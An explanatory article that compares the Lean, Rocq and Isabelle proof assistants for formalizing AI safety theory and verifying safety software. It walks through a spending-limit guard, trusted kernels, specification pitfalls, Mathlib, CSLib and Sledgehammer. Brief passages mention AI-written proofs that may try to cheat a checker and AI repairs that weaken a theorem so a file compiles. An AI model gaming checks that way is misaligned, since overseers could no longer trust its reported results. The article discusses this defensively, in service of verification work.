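# Choosing between Lean, Rocq and Isabelle for AI safety formalization

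## What are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, and what would an AI safety researcher use them for?

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the three most used proof assistants. People, and lately AI systems, use them to write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that a machine then checks. A proof on paper can skip steps that a competent reader will fill in, but a proof assistant rejects a proof if any step fails to follow from the axioms and rules of its logic. Mathematicians use these systems to check theorems, and engineers use them to show that a compiler or an operating system behaves as intended. AI safety researchers have reason to do both, because some of their theorems about agents rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook, and because their field depends on software that confines or monitors AI systems, where one bug can undo a lot of other work.

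Rocq is the oldest of the three. Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet started it in 1984 at the Rocquencourt site of Inria, France's national institute for computer science. In 1991, Christine Paulin extended its logic with inductive definitions, which build up numbers and lists step by step. Its developers called it Coq until 2025. The new name honours Rocquencourt, according to Rocq's history page.

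Lawrence Paulson began developing Isabelle at Cambridge in 1986. It was meant to support one particular type theory but grew into a generic proof assistant that can host many logics (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019, *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*). Isabelle/HOL, the version for higher-order logic, came out in 1991 and was mostly Tobias Nipkow's work, according to *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025). Nearly everyone who says "Isabelle" today means Isabelle/HOL.

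Lean is a generation younger. Leonardo de Moura made the first commit in July 2013, while at Microsoft Research. He wanted a platform for proof automation whose workings users could inspect, and mathematicians started using it later, according to Ullrich's *Lean*. The current version, Lean 4, dates from 2023 and is also a general-purpose programming language. The nonprofit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) has maintained it since that year.

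### A spending limit in three notations

Suppose an AI agent may spend money up to a limit. Each action has a cost. A guard adds that cost to the amount already spent. If the sum stays within the limit, the action goes ahead; otherwise the guard refuses it and the amount stays where it was. The theorem says that no sequence of actions takes spending above the limit. In Lean:

```
def step (limit spent cost : Nat) : Nat :=
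  if spent + cost ≤ limit then spent + cost else spent

def run (limit : Nat) : Nat → List Nat → Nat
  | spent, [] => spent
  | spent, cost :: rest => run limit (step limit spent cost) rest

theorem never_over (limit spent : Nat) (costs : List Nat)
    (h : spent ≤ limit) : run limit spent costs ≤ limit := by
  sorry
```

Here `step` is the guard, and `run` applies it to a list of costs, one after another. The theorem has a hypothesis, `h`: the agent starts within its limit. The word `sorry` marks the place where the proof belongs. In Rocq:

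```
Definition step (limit spent cost : nat) : nat :=
  if Nat.leb (spent + cost) limit then spent + cost else spent.

Fixpoint run (limit spent : nat) (costs : list nat) : nat :=
  match costs with
  | nil => spent
  | cons cost rest => run limit (step limit spent cost) rest
  end.

Theorem never_over : forall limit spent costs,
  spent <= limit -> run limit spent costs <= limit.
Proof. Admitted.
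```

And in Isabelle/HOL:

```
theory Spending imports Main begin

definition step :: "nat ⇒ nat ⇒ nat ⇒ nat" where
  "step limit spent cost =
     (if spent + cost ≤ limit then spent + cost else spent)"

fun run :: "nat ⇒ nat ⇒ nat list ⇒ nat" where
  "run limit spent [] = spent" |
  "run limit spent (cost # rest) = run limit (step limit spent cost) rest"

theorem never_over: "spent ≤ limit ⟹ run limit spent costs ≤ limit"
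  sorry

end
```

The proof is by induction on the list of costs. If the list is empty, `run` returns the starting amount, which is within the limit by hypothesis. Otherwise, the guard either allows or blocks the action with the first cost. If it allows the action, the new total is within the limit because the guard has checked this. If it blocks the action, the total doesn't change, so it is still within the limit. In both cases, the rest of the list starts from an amount within the limit, so the induction hypothesis applies.

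The induction hypothesis has to hold for every starting amount within the limit, because the amount changes after the first purchase. A common beginner's mistake in all three systems is to fix the starting amount before beginning the induction and then get stuck.

The user writes that argument with tactics, commands that each carry out one or more proof steps, rather than in logical primitives. After each tactic, the system displays the goals that remain. The `induction` tactic splits the theorem into cases for the empty list and the longer one, and another tactic splits on the guard's test. General-purpose tactics often finish the rest. Isabelle's `auto` solves as many goals as it can, mainly by simplifying, according to TU Munich's course slides. Until the proof is complete, the user can fill a gap with `sorry` in Lean and Isabelle or `Admitted` in Rocq and move on. All three systems will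 process a file that still has such gaps, so a file that loads without errors is no evidence of a finished proof. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) makes this point about a browser tool that runs the same examples in several proof assistants.

### What the kernel settles, and what it leaves open

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks whether a proof is valid. Tactics can be complex and buggy, but if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. The kernel also rejects an invalid proof that a language model guessed. People can therefore trust a proof without trusting its author, which accounts for much of the interest in proof assistants among people who worry about AI.

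The trusted base is everything a user still has to trust. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), an algebra project in which Python programs search for counterexamples and write them out as Lean proofs, lists its trusted base as the Lean kernel, the official definition of the goal and the permitted axioms. The search programs aren't included because, although they may miss a counterexample or write a file that Lean rejects, they can't get a false theorem past the kernel. Axioms are included because a bad one can prove anything. Lean can print every axiom that a theorem relies on. Three are standard, and `sorryAx` in the list means that the proof, or a result it uses, is incomplete.

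The trusted base grows when someone runs the verified program. A theorem about `step` is about a mathematical function. To apply it to the compiled guard on a server, one must also trust Lean's compiler, as ammkrn points out in *Type Checking in Lean 4*. One must also trust the runtime and any other code the guard calls.

The specification, the formal statement of what the system is supposed to do, can also be wrong. Suppose an engineer prefers to talk about the remaining budget and states the theorem as `limit - run limit spent costs ≥ 0`, which looks equivalent. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero in all three systems (0 − 1 = 0, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns), so the statement is true of any guard, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of it even for a guard that approves every purchase.

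The version in the code above is better but still incomplete. A guard that refuses everything satisfies it, and the model omits refunds, simultaneous purchases, and payment processors that charge more than they quoted. Nagashima distinguishes verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which asks whether the statement captures the requirement. No kernel does validation. The same problem arises whenever someone moves a theorem between systems. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), on rebuilding a verified C compiler in Lean, notes that Lean can accept a proof of a mistranslated proposition. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, thinks the risk is modest in mathematics, where the definitions mostly exist already, and serious in real-world problems. Paulson particularly criticises work in computer security, where authors have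 often set up the model in a way that favours the result they want. Much of AI safety resembles computer security more than number theory in this respect.

### Dependent types, proof terms and the LCF approach

Despite the similarities described so far, the three systems differ in what a type can express and in what remains after a proof is finished.

Lean and Rocq use dependent type theory, in which types can depend on values. In Lean, for example, the type `{ s : Nat // s ≤ limit }` contains the amounts that don't exceed `limit`. If the guard has that return type, its definition must supply a proof of the bound along with each number it returns, or Lean rejects it. Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, a simpler typed logic with functions and Booleans, in which types can't depend on values such as `limit`. The bound therefore has to be stated in the theorem, as in the code above.

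Whether a system has dependent types makes no noticeable difference for a spending limit, but it does for objects that come in sizes, such as vectors of length *n*. *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2025) puts the length into the type. This rules out reading past the end of an array, and it requires extra proofs and conversions between lengths that are equal but written differently. Paulson objects in *Why not just use Lean?* that a dependently typed system treats T(N+1) and T(1+N) as different types. Lean's FAQ page claims an "overwhelming consensus" among mathematicians that dependent types suit mathematics better. Paulson answers that a group working in Isabelle managed advanced mathematics without them, once they stopped trying to turn everything into a type. Both sides are promoting their own systems. A theorem about a finite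 set of agents with probabilities and utilities can probably be formalized comfortably in either logic, and the libraries will matter more.

The object left when a proof is finished matters more for checking. In Lean and Rocq, it is a term, a piece of data in the same language as the programs. For example, in the *ProofObjects* chapter of the Rocq textbook Software Foundations, `ev_SS 2 (ev_SS 0 ev_0)` is a complete proof that 4 is even. `ev_0` is evidence that 0 is even, and `ev_SS` takes a number with evidence that it is even and returns evidence for the number two higher. Tactics are a convenient way to build such terms. The kernel type-checks only the proof term; the tactics never reach it, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) says of Lean. Because the term is a complete record of the proof, a separate program by a different author can check it again, even years later on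 another machine.

Isabelle follows an older idea, the LCF approach, named after the proof assistant Logic for Computable Functions. Robin Milner had built a first version at Stanford by 1972, but it kept running out of memory because it stored whole proofs. For its successor at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. This is safe because theorems have a protected data type, `thm`, and the programming language ensures that only the kernel's inference rules can create values of that type. If Isabelle holds a `thm` stating that "spending stays within the limit", then a chain of valid inferences produced it, even though no record of the chain exists.

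Isabelle ordinarily produces no certificate that a sceptic can check elsewhere, though it can record proof terms on request. The sceptic therefore has to trust Isabelle's kernel, as Paulson concedes. He argues that storing giant terms wastes memory and that a proof text people can read offers a better kind of assurance. Lean's developers reply that exporting proofs for independent checking is more important than ever because AI systems now write very large ones. Paulson's argument is reasonable for a team reading its own colleagues' proofs, but it is weaker when the author is a model that nobody trusts and the proof is longer than anyone will read.

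### Constructive and classical proof

In classical logic, the sentence "this agent will either request a purchase above its limit at some point, or it never will" follows from the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is true or false. In constructive logic, a proof of "A or B" must establish which of the two holds, and a proof that something exists must show how to construct it. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever request such a purchase, so no constructive proof of the sentence covers all agents.

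Rocq is constructive by default because constructive proofs contain procedures, which Rocq can extract as verified programs in languages such as OCaml and Haskell. To keep extraction working, Rocq separates statements that carry computational content from those that don't, and confines classical reasoning to the second kind, as *Computing with Classical Real Numbers* (2008) describes. The spending-limit code shows a trace of this separation. Rocq's guard calls `Nat.leb`, a function that computes true or false, while the theorem uses `<=`, a proposition. Lean's version uses `≤` in both places because Lean automatically finds the matching decision procedure. In Isabelle/HOL, propositions are Booleans.

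Users can add excluded middle to Rocq as an axiom, and it is known to be consistent with the rest of the logic. *Flag-Based Big-Step Semantics* (2016) does this and labels each proof that needs the axiom "(classical)". The labels matter to anyone reusing the work because, as *Classical Mathematics for a Constructive World* (2010) points out, a classical proof can use any constructive theorem, but a constructive proof can't use a classical one without inheriting its axioms.

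Rocq's libraries therefore differ in the logic they assume. Its standard real numbers use classical axioms, including one that says you can always decide which of two reals is larger. The C-CoRN library develops analysis constructively. MathComp-Analysis began partly because its developers wanted stronger classical axioms than the existing libraries assumed, and its classical logic is still a separate package, with a release in August 2026. Boldo and colleagues, who want to convince working mathematicians, assume classical logic because they found in an earlier project that avoiding it could make statements needlessly complicated. They take their real numbers from the Coquelicot library and their logical axioms from MathComp-Analysis, but they can't adopt all of MathComp-Analysis because its hierarchy of algebraic structures clashes with Coquelicot's. This clash has more to do with algebra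 than logic, but it shows that libraries built separately for the same mathematics can be incompatible.

Paulson goes further and argues that an "obsession" with constructive proof kept Rocq from catching on in mathematics and let Lean take over there. He originally developed Isabelle, a rival system, but Boldo's experience lends his view some support. Lean's logic isn't inherently classical either, but its main mathematics library, Mathlib, uses the axiom of choice freely. Isabelle/HOL is classical from the start. The difference between constructive and classical logic begins to matter with real-valued utilities and probabilities, which most theory about agents uses. It doesn't affect a spending limit in whole cents, where comparison is a plain computation.

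### Three uses in AI safety

*Formalizing safety theory.* A researcher may want to make every assumption behind a theorem about agents, learning or oversight explicit. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics, includes Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that if two rational agents have the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates are equal. The proof is short on paper, and most of the formal work goes into defining "common knowledge". For this use, a researcher needs a library that already contains the probability, analysis and game theory the theorem relies on, in a form that lets a non-specialist read the theorem's statement.

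*Verifying safety infrastructure.* A researcher could verify software that runs, isolates or guards an AI system, such as an operating system kernel, a sandbox or a real version of the spending guard. One large precedent is the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps cloud customers' machines apart, which Amazon Web Services announced in December 2025. Paulson reports that its core has an Isabelle/HOL proof of confidentiality and integrity, and that the effort took three years and 260,000 lines. This use requires an accurate formal model of the programming language and the machine, and a reliable link between the code that runs and the code the theorem describes.

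*Checking proofs written by AI.* According to Nagashima, Anthropic and a partner called Theorem recently used Anthropic's model Claude to write Rocq-checked proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries can't crash, within stated assumptions and input bounds. According to Lean FRO's *About* page, someone submitted a 1.2-million-line Lean proof about a problem of Paul Erdős to a public leaderboard in July 2026. No one is going to read a proof that long. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, so a user should check them as if the author were trying to cheat. It also lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for the strictest checks. Checking such proofs requires a checker that holds up against an author searching for its weak points, and a theorem statement that the author had no chance to alter.

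## What do Lean and Mathlib offer, and what do they cost to use?

Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, is the main reason people who formalize theory choose Lean. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that other proof assistants exist, but Lean is the one with Mathlib. The library is free, and its parts fit together unusually well. The drawback is that Lean and Mathlib both change every month, and the changes break some existing proofs that depend on them.

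### One library with one set of definitions

Mathlib is a single project with one definition of the real numbers and one of a measure. Everything later in the library builds on these definitions, so a theorem about probabilities can use a theorem about limits without conversion. In Rocq and Isabelle, much of the mathematics is in separate packages whose authors can each choose their own definitions. Boldo and colleagues had to deal with two Rocq analysis libraries that organize algebra in incompatible ways.

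Mathlib gets its generality from type classes. A type class is a named set of operations and laws. `CommMonoid`, for example, describes a multiplication that is associative and commutative and has an identity element. An instance is code showing that a particular type, such as the integers, has those operations and obeys those laws. When someone applies a lemma about commutative monoids to integers, Lean finds the instance automatically, so nobody has to restate the lemma.

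The spending guard from the previous section used natural numbers, but its argument never relied on any fact about them. One step of it can therefore be much more general:

```
variable {M : Type*} [Add M] [LE M] [DecidableLE M]

def step (limit spent cost : M) : M :=
  if spent + cost ≤ limit then spent + cost else spent

theorem step_le {limit spent cost : M} (h : spent ≤ limit) :
    step limit spent cost ≤ limit := by
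  grind [step]
```

The square brackets require a type `M` with an addition, a relation `≤`, and a procedure for deciding whether `≤` holds. Whole cents and fractions qualify. So does a pair of budgets, such as dollars and processor hours, compared component by component. The guard then refuses any action that would exceed either limit.

A stronger theorem needs `M` to satisfy more laws. Suppose the team wants to show that if the guard refuses a purchase, it would also refuse a more expensive one. The proof uses the fact that adding the same amount to both sides of an inequality preserves it, so `M` has to be an ordered monoid. Mathlib used to have a single class for ordered monoids. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) explains why the maintainers split it into one class for the algebra, one for the order and one for the law that connects them. Mathlib had needed separate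 classes for the many combinations of order and algebra, and Lean has to search them all before it can conclude that an instance doesn't exist. The split cut the time Lean spent on such searches by 20% and the time to compile Mathlib by 6%. A similar change to the classes for structure-preserving maps cut the work of a build by 19%. These changes benefit Mathlib, but any outside project that mentioned the old classes had to update its code.

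Anyone can propose a change to Mathlib, but a maintainer has to approve it. Lean checks the proofs, so reviewers spend their time on design questions, such as whether a definition is the right one, whether a lemma is general enough and where it belongs. In August 2025 there were about 30 maintainers, many of them with teaching jobs, and about 1,500 open proposals, a few of which had been under review for more than two months. A safety team therefore can't count on getting its own material into Mathlib by a deadline. It does benefit from the reviewing, because it can use definitions of "measure" and "expectation" that many specialists have read and that thousands of later theorems depend on, but it still has to write its own definitions of "agent" and "oversight".

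### Which parts of safety theory it covers

In Mathlib, probability, integration, limits and order theory all use the same real numbers and the same `≤`. A typical theorem about a learning agent combines several of these fields. The agent chooses actions partly at random, so the theorem needs probability. The agent's expected reward is an integral, and a claim that its behaviour settles down is about limits. Preferences are orders, and an optimal policy is often a fixed point of an operation on an ordered space.

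The closest thing to a test of that mixture comes from pure mathematics. A Banach lattice is a complete normed vector space with a compatible order, so its theory uses analysis and order theory throughout. Taylor reports that in 2026 David Muñoz-Lahoz, with AI writing the code, put the core theory of Banach lattices into a reusable Lean library within two months. Mathlib didn't have that theory, but it had enough analysis and order theory for one person using AI to formalize it quickly.

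Taylor says Mathlib covers most of an undergraduate degree, a substantial part of graduate school and selected research topics. It covers measure theory, integration, general analysis and lattice theory well. Baanen and colleagues acknowledge that Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs was still stronger in complex analysis in August 2025. Few safety theorems need complex analysis, though.

Safety researchers are more likely to run into Mathlib's gaps in learning theory. *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* had to supply Gaussian Lipschitz concentration, the result that a smooth function of many independent Gaussian variables is rarely far from its mean. It also gave the first formal proof of Dudley's entropy integral theorem, which bounds how large a family of random quantities can get, using the number of small balls needed to cover the family. Results of this kind appear in most proofs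 that a model's error on new data will be close to its error on training data. StatsMLlib, a separate library built on Mathlib, now has 90 modules on this material, with no unfinished proofs and no added axioms. Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* describes another library, meant to define learning algorithms and connect the definitions to code that runs.

Mathlib also lacks most of game theory and decision theory. Aumann's theorem is in Lean Pool, and the company Axiom announced EconLib, a formalization of economic theory, in June 2026, according to the Lean FRO. A team working on bargaining or mechanism design will probably need to write many of its own definitions or read other people's very carefully.

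### Size, and the libraries that AI writes

Mathlib had 1.9 million lines in August 2025 and 2.5 million in October 2026, so it grew by nearly a third in 14 months. AI-written Lean is growing much faster. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, gives these figures for October:

| Lean repository | Lines | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | Mostly people, with mandatory human review |
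| Tau Ceti | Over 3 million | AI agents, on plans that people approve |
| Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem | Over 13 million | Mostly AI |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | Over 50 million | A project for a single theorem |

A repository's line count is a poor measure of how useful it is to other people. The two largest repositories were each built to prove one theorem, and most of their contents were never meant to be a library.

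The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative started Tau Ceti in July 2026, and it passed Mathlib in length within about three months. People write roadmaps that specify which mathematics to formalize, AI agents write all the code, and AI reviewers judge each change against published rubrics. The rubrics include checks for mistranslated definitions and for statements that are true only because they are vacuous. According to the project's README, definitions written by AI are untrustworthy at first, and confidence in them has to come from later theorems built on them. Also according to the README, Tau Ceti does not try to match Mathlib at organizing and clarifying mathematics.

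A safety team can accept a Tau Ceti theorem whose statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, however the proof was produced, because the kernel has checked it. If the statement uses Tau Ceti's own definitions, somebody has to read those first. The roadmap themes so far, such as algebraic groups and partial differential equations, are not closely related to AI safety. But outsiders can propose roadmaps if they pay for the AI that writes the code, and concentration inequalities would be an obvious candidate.

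### Who pays for Lean

According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the Lean FRO will disband after five years, which means around 2028, and become a nonprofit foundation like those behind Linux and Rust. Its initial philanthropic funding included $5 million from Simons Foundation International. In July 2025, Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million to the FRO and another $5 million to Mathlib, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

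Gerko's gift to Mathlib created the Mathlib Initiative, which launched that September and gives the volunteer project some paid support. In *The Mathlib Initiative*, Commelin (2026) lists its main problems as review times, documentation and coordination between projects.

Amazon became the Lean FRO's biggest donor in July 2026. Amazon Science's *Amazon is investing in the Lean Focused Research Organization* calls the gift the largest single donation in the FRO's history, which puts it above $5 million. Amazon says it wants to prove that AI agents stay within the limits their owners set, and it already uses Lean to verify the policy language that expresses those limits in one of its products. It says it funds an outside organization because customers and regulators find it easier to trust a tool they can inspect.

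The Lean FRO isn't entirely independent of Amazon, since its chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, is also an Amazon employee. Still, Lean is open source and has several large backers, so a team that adopts it in 2026 runs little risk that it will be abandoned. The greater risk is that its priorities will change. The Lean FRO (2026) has switched from yearly to six-month roadmaps because the field moves too fast for a yearly plan.

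### CSLib and StatLib

Mathlib excludes a good deal of computer science because its maintainers don't count it as mathematics for the library's purposes. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of labelled transition systems, which consist of states, labels and a relation that specifies which labelled steps lead from one state to another. They are a natural model of an agent acting in an environment, or of a sandbox handling requests. Two states are bisimilar if each can copy every step of the other and the resulting states are also bisimilar. A team could use bisimilarity to show that a simple model of its sandbox behaves just like a detailed one, and then prove its safety theorem about the simple model.

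CSLib is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib did for mathematics. It launched officially on 20 February 2026, backed by people from Amazon, Google DeepMind and several universities. The plan combines a library of models of computation, algorithms and logics with an intermediate language called Boole. Tools would translate ordinary code into Boole so that the code's correctness becomes a set of Lean theorems. In February, Boole was a prototype, and Barrett and colleagues called the amount of computer science in Lean "quite limited". *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes the library's first shared abstractions, which cover how programs execute step by step.

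CSLib's treatment of running time is relevant to AI safety because many theories of oversight involve a weak judge supervising a stronger system, and "weak" usually means limited in computing time. CSLib's `TimeM` type pairs each result with a measure of the time taken to compute it. The programmer puts a tick next to every operation that should count, and Lean adds up the ticks. For merge sort with a tick at each comparison, Barrett and colleagues state one theorem that the output is a sorted rearrangement of the input, and another that sorting *n* items takes at most *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons.

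But the author places the ticks by hand, and if one is missing, Lean will accept a proof that the algorithm is faster than it is. The method also can't show that no algorithm beats a given speed, which a theorem about the limits of a weak judge would need. CSLib's developers plan explicit machine models for such proofs.

StatLib, a library for mathematical statistics, followed in June 2026. It is younger than CSLib and its version number is still 0.1.

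### Lean as a programming language, and the grind tactic

Lean's developers wrote most of Lean 4 in Lean. Users can prove theorems about the `step` function above and also compile and run it. They also write new tactics and notation in Lean, so a team that needs special-purpose automation doesn't have to learn a second language.

Lean has gaps as a language for production software. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, the FRO plans to work on performance and array handling, but most of that work is design, with implementation starting in 2027. The FRO won't invest in a debugger because it considers AI agents already good at finding bugs. Python programs can call Lean through a bridge called Nerodia, whose interface is still limited. The FRO has made the bridge a priority because it doesn't expect AI developers to give up Python.

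Lean users now do much of their everyday proving with `grind`, a general-purpose tactic that the FRO shipped in August 2025. It assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares the tactic's store of known facts to a whiteboard that several engines share. One engine groups terms that must be equal. Another looks for library lemmas that match a term on the whiteboard and adds what they imply. Others split the problem into cases or do arithmetic.

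In `step_le`, `grind` starts with the hypothesis that `spent` is within the limit and the assumption that the result of `step` is not. The definition of `step` contains an `if`, so `grind` splits into the same two cases as the proof by hand, one where the guard allows the action and one where it refuses. In each case the facts `grind` has collected contradict the assumption, and `grind` turns the contradiction into an ordinary proof term for the kernel to check.

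On harder theorems, people still supply the plan. Lean's home page has a proof that there are infinitely many primes, in which `grind` closes most of the steps. A person supplied the idea of taking a prime factor of *n*! + 1 and named the lemmas that `grind` should use. `grind` uses lemmas that someone has marked for it or that the user names. Unlike a hammer, it doesn't search all of Mathlib for relevant facts.

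`grind` is poorly suited to puzzles with enormous numbers of cases, such as a large Sudoku written as true-or-false constraints. Lean has `bv_decide` for those, which sends the problem to an external solver and checks the certificate it returns. On problems about whole numbers, *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) found that `grind` did better than Lean-SMT, which relies on an external solver, but worse than the paper's own tool, QuerySMT.

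`grind` depends on hand-tuned rules about which lemmas to try and when to split into cases, and changing a rule can help one proof and break another. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) found that replacing a rule with a learned one gained about as many proofs as it lost. They did better by running the ordinary tactic first and using the learned rule only when that failed. One learned rule added this way proved five theorems on which `grind` otherwise ran out of time. The FRO can't protect old proofs this way each time it improves `grind`, so its improvements will sometimes break proofs that worked the month before.

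### What the upgrades cost

Lean has a new release every month. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists 17 builds of StatLib between 2 July and 22 November 2026, for 16 versions and pre-releases of Lean. StatLib's own version number didn't change in that time.

Each upgrade can break proofs in several ways. The most common is a renamed lemma, which Mathlib handles well by keeping the old name working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one. Other breakages are harder to predict. Suppose a proof calls `simp`, which simplifies a goal with every suitable rule in the library, and then rewrites a particular expression in what remains. If someone adds a simplification rule to Mathlib, `simp` may simplify the goal further and remove that expression, so the rewrite fails even though the theorem is still true. In *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, van Doorn, Ebner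 and Lewis (2020) blamed tactics of this kind, together with type classes, for much of the difficulty of maintaining Mathlib. Mathlib now has a program that warns authors about this pattern, and outside projects can use it too.

The worst upgrade so far was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which was not backwards compatible. *The Lean mathematical library* warned in 2019 that the size of the job was hard to predict. The community moved about a million lines in ten months, using a translation program. The port left more than 5,000 notes in the code where the translation was awkward, and about 1,500 of them remained in August 2025.

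A team can avoid the work of upgrading by staying on one version of Mathlib, which is usually the right choice for a finished paper. But the project then can't use anything added to Mathlib later, and two projects on different versions can't be combined until someone upgrades one of them. The Simons Foundation writes that future researchers can use the lemmas in Mathlib perpetually. This is true because anyone who changes Mathlib has to repair whatever the change breaks within it. The owners of a safety library outside Mathlib have to repair it themselves when changes to Mathlib break it.

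Language models have this problem too, because they learned Mathlib as it stood when their training data ended and use names that have since been changed or removed. An agent that runs its code gets a deprecation warning and corrects itself, but only if the name changed within the last several months, and training data is often older than that. In late 2026, this is more of a nuisance than an obstacle, since agents can search the current source. Taylor says that having AI formalize a paper was far from trivial in February but has become much easier since.

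AI also does more and more of the repairs. Tau Ceti's updater checks hourly for a new version of Mathlib, and AI workers fix whatever fails. A safety team could do the same for the cost of using the model, but it would have to check that no repair had weakened a theorem to make the file compile.

The last drawback is that Mathlib's conventions suit mathematicians. Its real numbers are exact, while a deployed guard uses machine integers or floating-point numbers, so somebody has to relate the two. Some of its conventions can also mislead a safety researcher. Mathlib gives the integral of a function the value 0 if the function isn't integrable, because this keeps the statements of many lemmas short. A theorem that an agent's expected harm is at most 1 is therefore trivially true if the harm is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite expectation, which is the case that ought to worry people. Stating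 integrability as a separate condition fixes this. Baanen and colleagues describe a prototype that warns about a similar problem, the kind of subtraction that spoiled the remaining-budget theorem.

### Momentum and coverage

Lean trails Isabelle on the best-known count of formalized theorems, although it gets most of the attention. Freek Wiedijk's page *Formalizing 100 Theorems* tracks which theorems from a popular list have been proved in each system. In September 2026, Isabelle and the related system HOL Light each had 95, Lean had 83 and Rocq had 80.

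Isabelle and HOL Light had a long head start, and much of their lead consists of classical results that Lean's users haven't got round to formalizing. For instance, Wiedijk's page has no Lean entry for the impossibility of trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, though it lists a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, for which Rocq has no entry. The list barely reflects two announcements made in the month of that count, Anthropic's of a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's of Lean-verified results on the Navier–Stokes equations. Fermat's Last Theorem is on the list, but it counts for one point, the same as the irrationality of the square root of 2.

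Wiedijk calls the list "rather arbitrary" and most of its theorems elementary, and he doesn't try to record every formalization. The list has nothing from learning theory or software verification, and the counts don't distinguish a theorem in a well-maintained library from one in a repository that hasn't been updated for years. A gap of 12 theorems between Isabelle and Lean is therefore weak evidence of which would serve a safety team better. A more useful test is to state the team's own main theorem in each system, without proving it, and count the missing definitions.

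## What do Isabelle's Sledgehammer and Archive of Formal Proofs offer?

Isabelle's two main attractions are Sledgehammer, which finds many small proofs automatically, and the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a refereed collection of more than 900 formal developments that its maintainers keep compatible with new Isabelle releases. Sledgehammer is a hammer, a tool that sends a proof goal and selected library facts to external automatic provers and rebuilds the proofs they find inside the proof assistant. Rocq and Lean have hammers too, but their dependent types make hammers harder to build.

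### One goal through Sledgehammer

Suppose a training scheme subtracts a penalty *c* from an agent's score for every rule the agent breaks. One plan breaks *a* rules and another breaks *b*. If *a* is larger and the penalty is positive, the plan that breaks *a* rules should score lower. Two parts of the project happen to write the product in different ways, so the goal looks like this in Isabelle:

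```
lemma "b < a ⟹ 0 < c ⟹ (- a) * c < - (c * b)" for a b c :: real
```

The inequality is adapted from Paulson's slides for the Vampire Workshop 2024, where he remarks that such a goal isn't hard but requires four facts. In this case, the facts are that *xy* = *yx*, that (−*x*)*y* = −(*xy*), that negating both sides of an inequality reverses it, and that multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves it. A user working by hand would have to know each fact's name in Isabelle's library.

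Sledgehammer has to find those four among the thousands of lemmas that Isabelle has loaded. Its oldest filter, MePo, starts from the symbols in the goal, which here are multiplication, minus, zero and less-than. It gives more weight to lemmas that contain more of these symbols and fewer others, so the law *xy* = *yx* ranks well above a lemma about the area of a circle. MePo takes the best lemmas, adds their symbols to its list and repeats until it has enough lemmas. A newer filter, MaSh, uses machine learning to predict which lemmas help with which symbols.

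The number of lemmas a prover receives considerably affects how many goals it solves. In *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (Desharnais, Vukmirović et al., 2022), the strongest prover, cvc5, solved 1,309 of 5,000 goals with 16 lemmas per goal, 2,779 with 512, and slightly fewer with 1,024. A short list often omits a lemma the proof needs, while a very long one gives the prover too many useless things to try.

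Sledgehammer then adds the negation of the goal to the selected facts and translates everything into a logic the provers accept. The library states *xy* = *yx* for many types of number at once, so Sledgehammer makes a copy for real numbers only. This step, called monomorphization, is most of the translation the penalty goal needs. Goals with unnamed functions need more. For example, filtering a list by *Q* and then by *P* is the same as filtering it once by the function `λx. Q x ∧ P x`. Many provers have no `λ`, so Sledgehammer can write the function as `S (B conj Q) P`, where `S` and `B` are operators for combining functions, and add axioms that define them.

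Several provers work on the translated problem in parallel, each searching for a contradiction. In the penalty example, a prover can rewrite (−*a*)*c* as −(*ac*), remove the minus signs by reversing the inequality, and swap *c* and *b*. The negated goal is now that *bc* < *ac* is false, which contradicts the fact about multiplying by a positive number. Desharnais and Blanchette list eight commonly used provers. Some, such as E and Vampire, are general logical provers, and others, such as cvc5 and Z3, are SMT solvers, which have built-in procedures for arithmetic and similar theories. Running several helps because they succeed on different goals. Böhme and Nipkow found in *Sledgehammer: Judgement Day* (2010) that running three provers for five seconds each led to as many finished proofs as running the best single prover for two minutes.

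The successful prover reports which facts it used, and often some of them are unnecessary. Sledgehammer can minimize the list by removing one fact at a time and rerunning the prover, putting the fact back if the proof fails. Böhme and Nipkow could drop 30% of the facts on average, and one list shrank from 52 facts to 3.

The last step is to rebuild the proof. Sledgehammer usually discards the external prover's argument and keeps only the names of the facts. It passes them to Metis, a smaller prover inside Isabelle whose every inference goes through the kernel. Metis has to search for a proof all over again, but with four facts instead of several hundred this typically takes under a second. The user then pastes a line like this one into the file:

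```
by (metis mult.commute mult_minus_left mult_strict_right_mono
      neg_less_iff_less)
```

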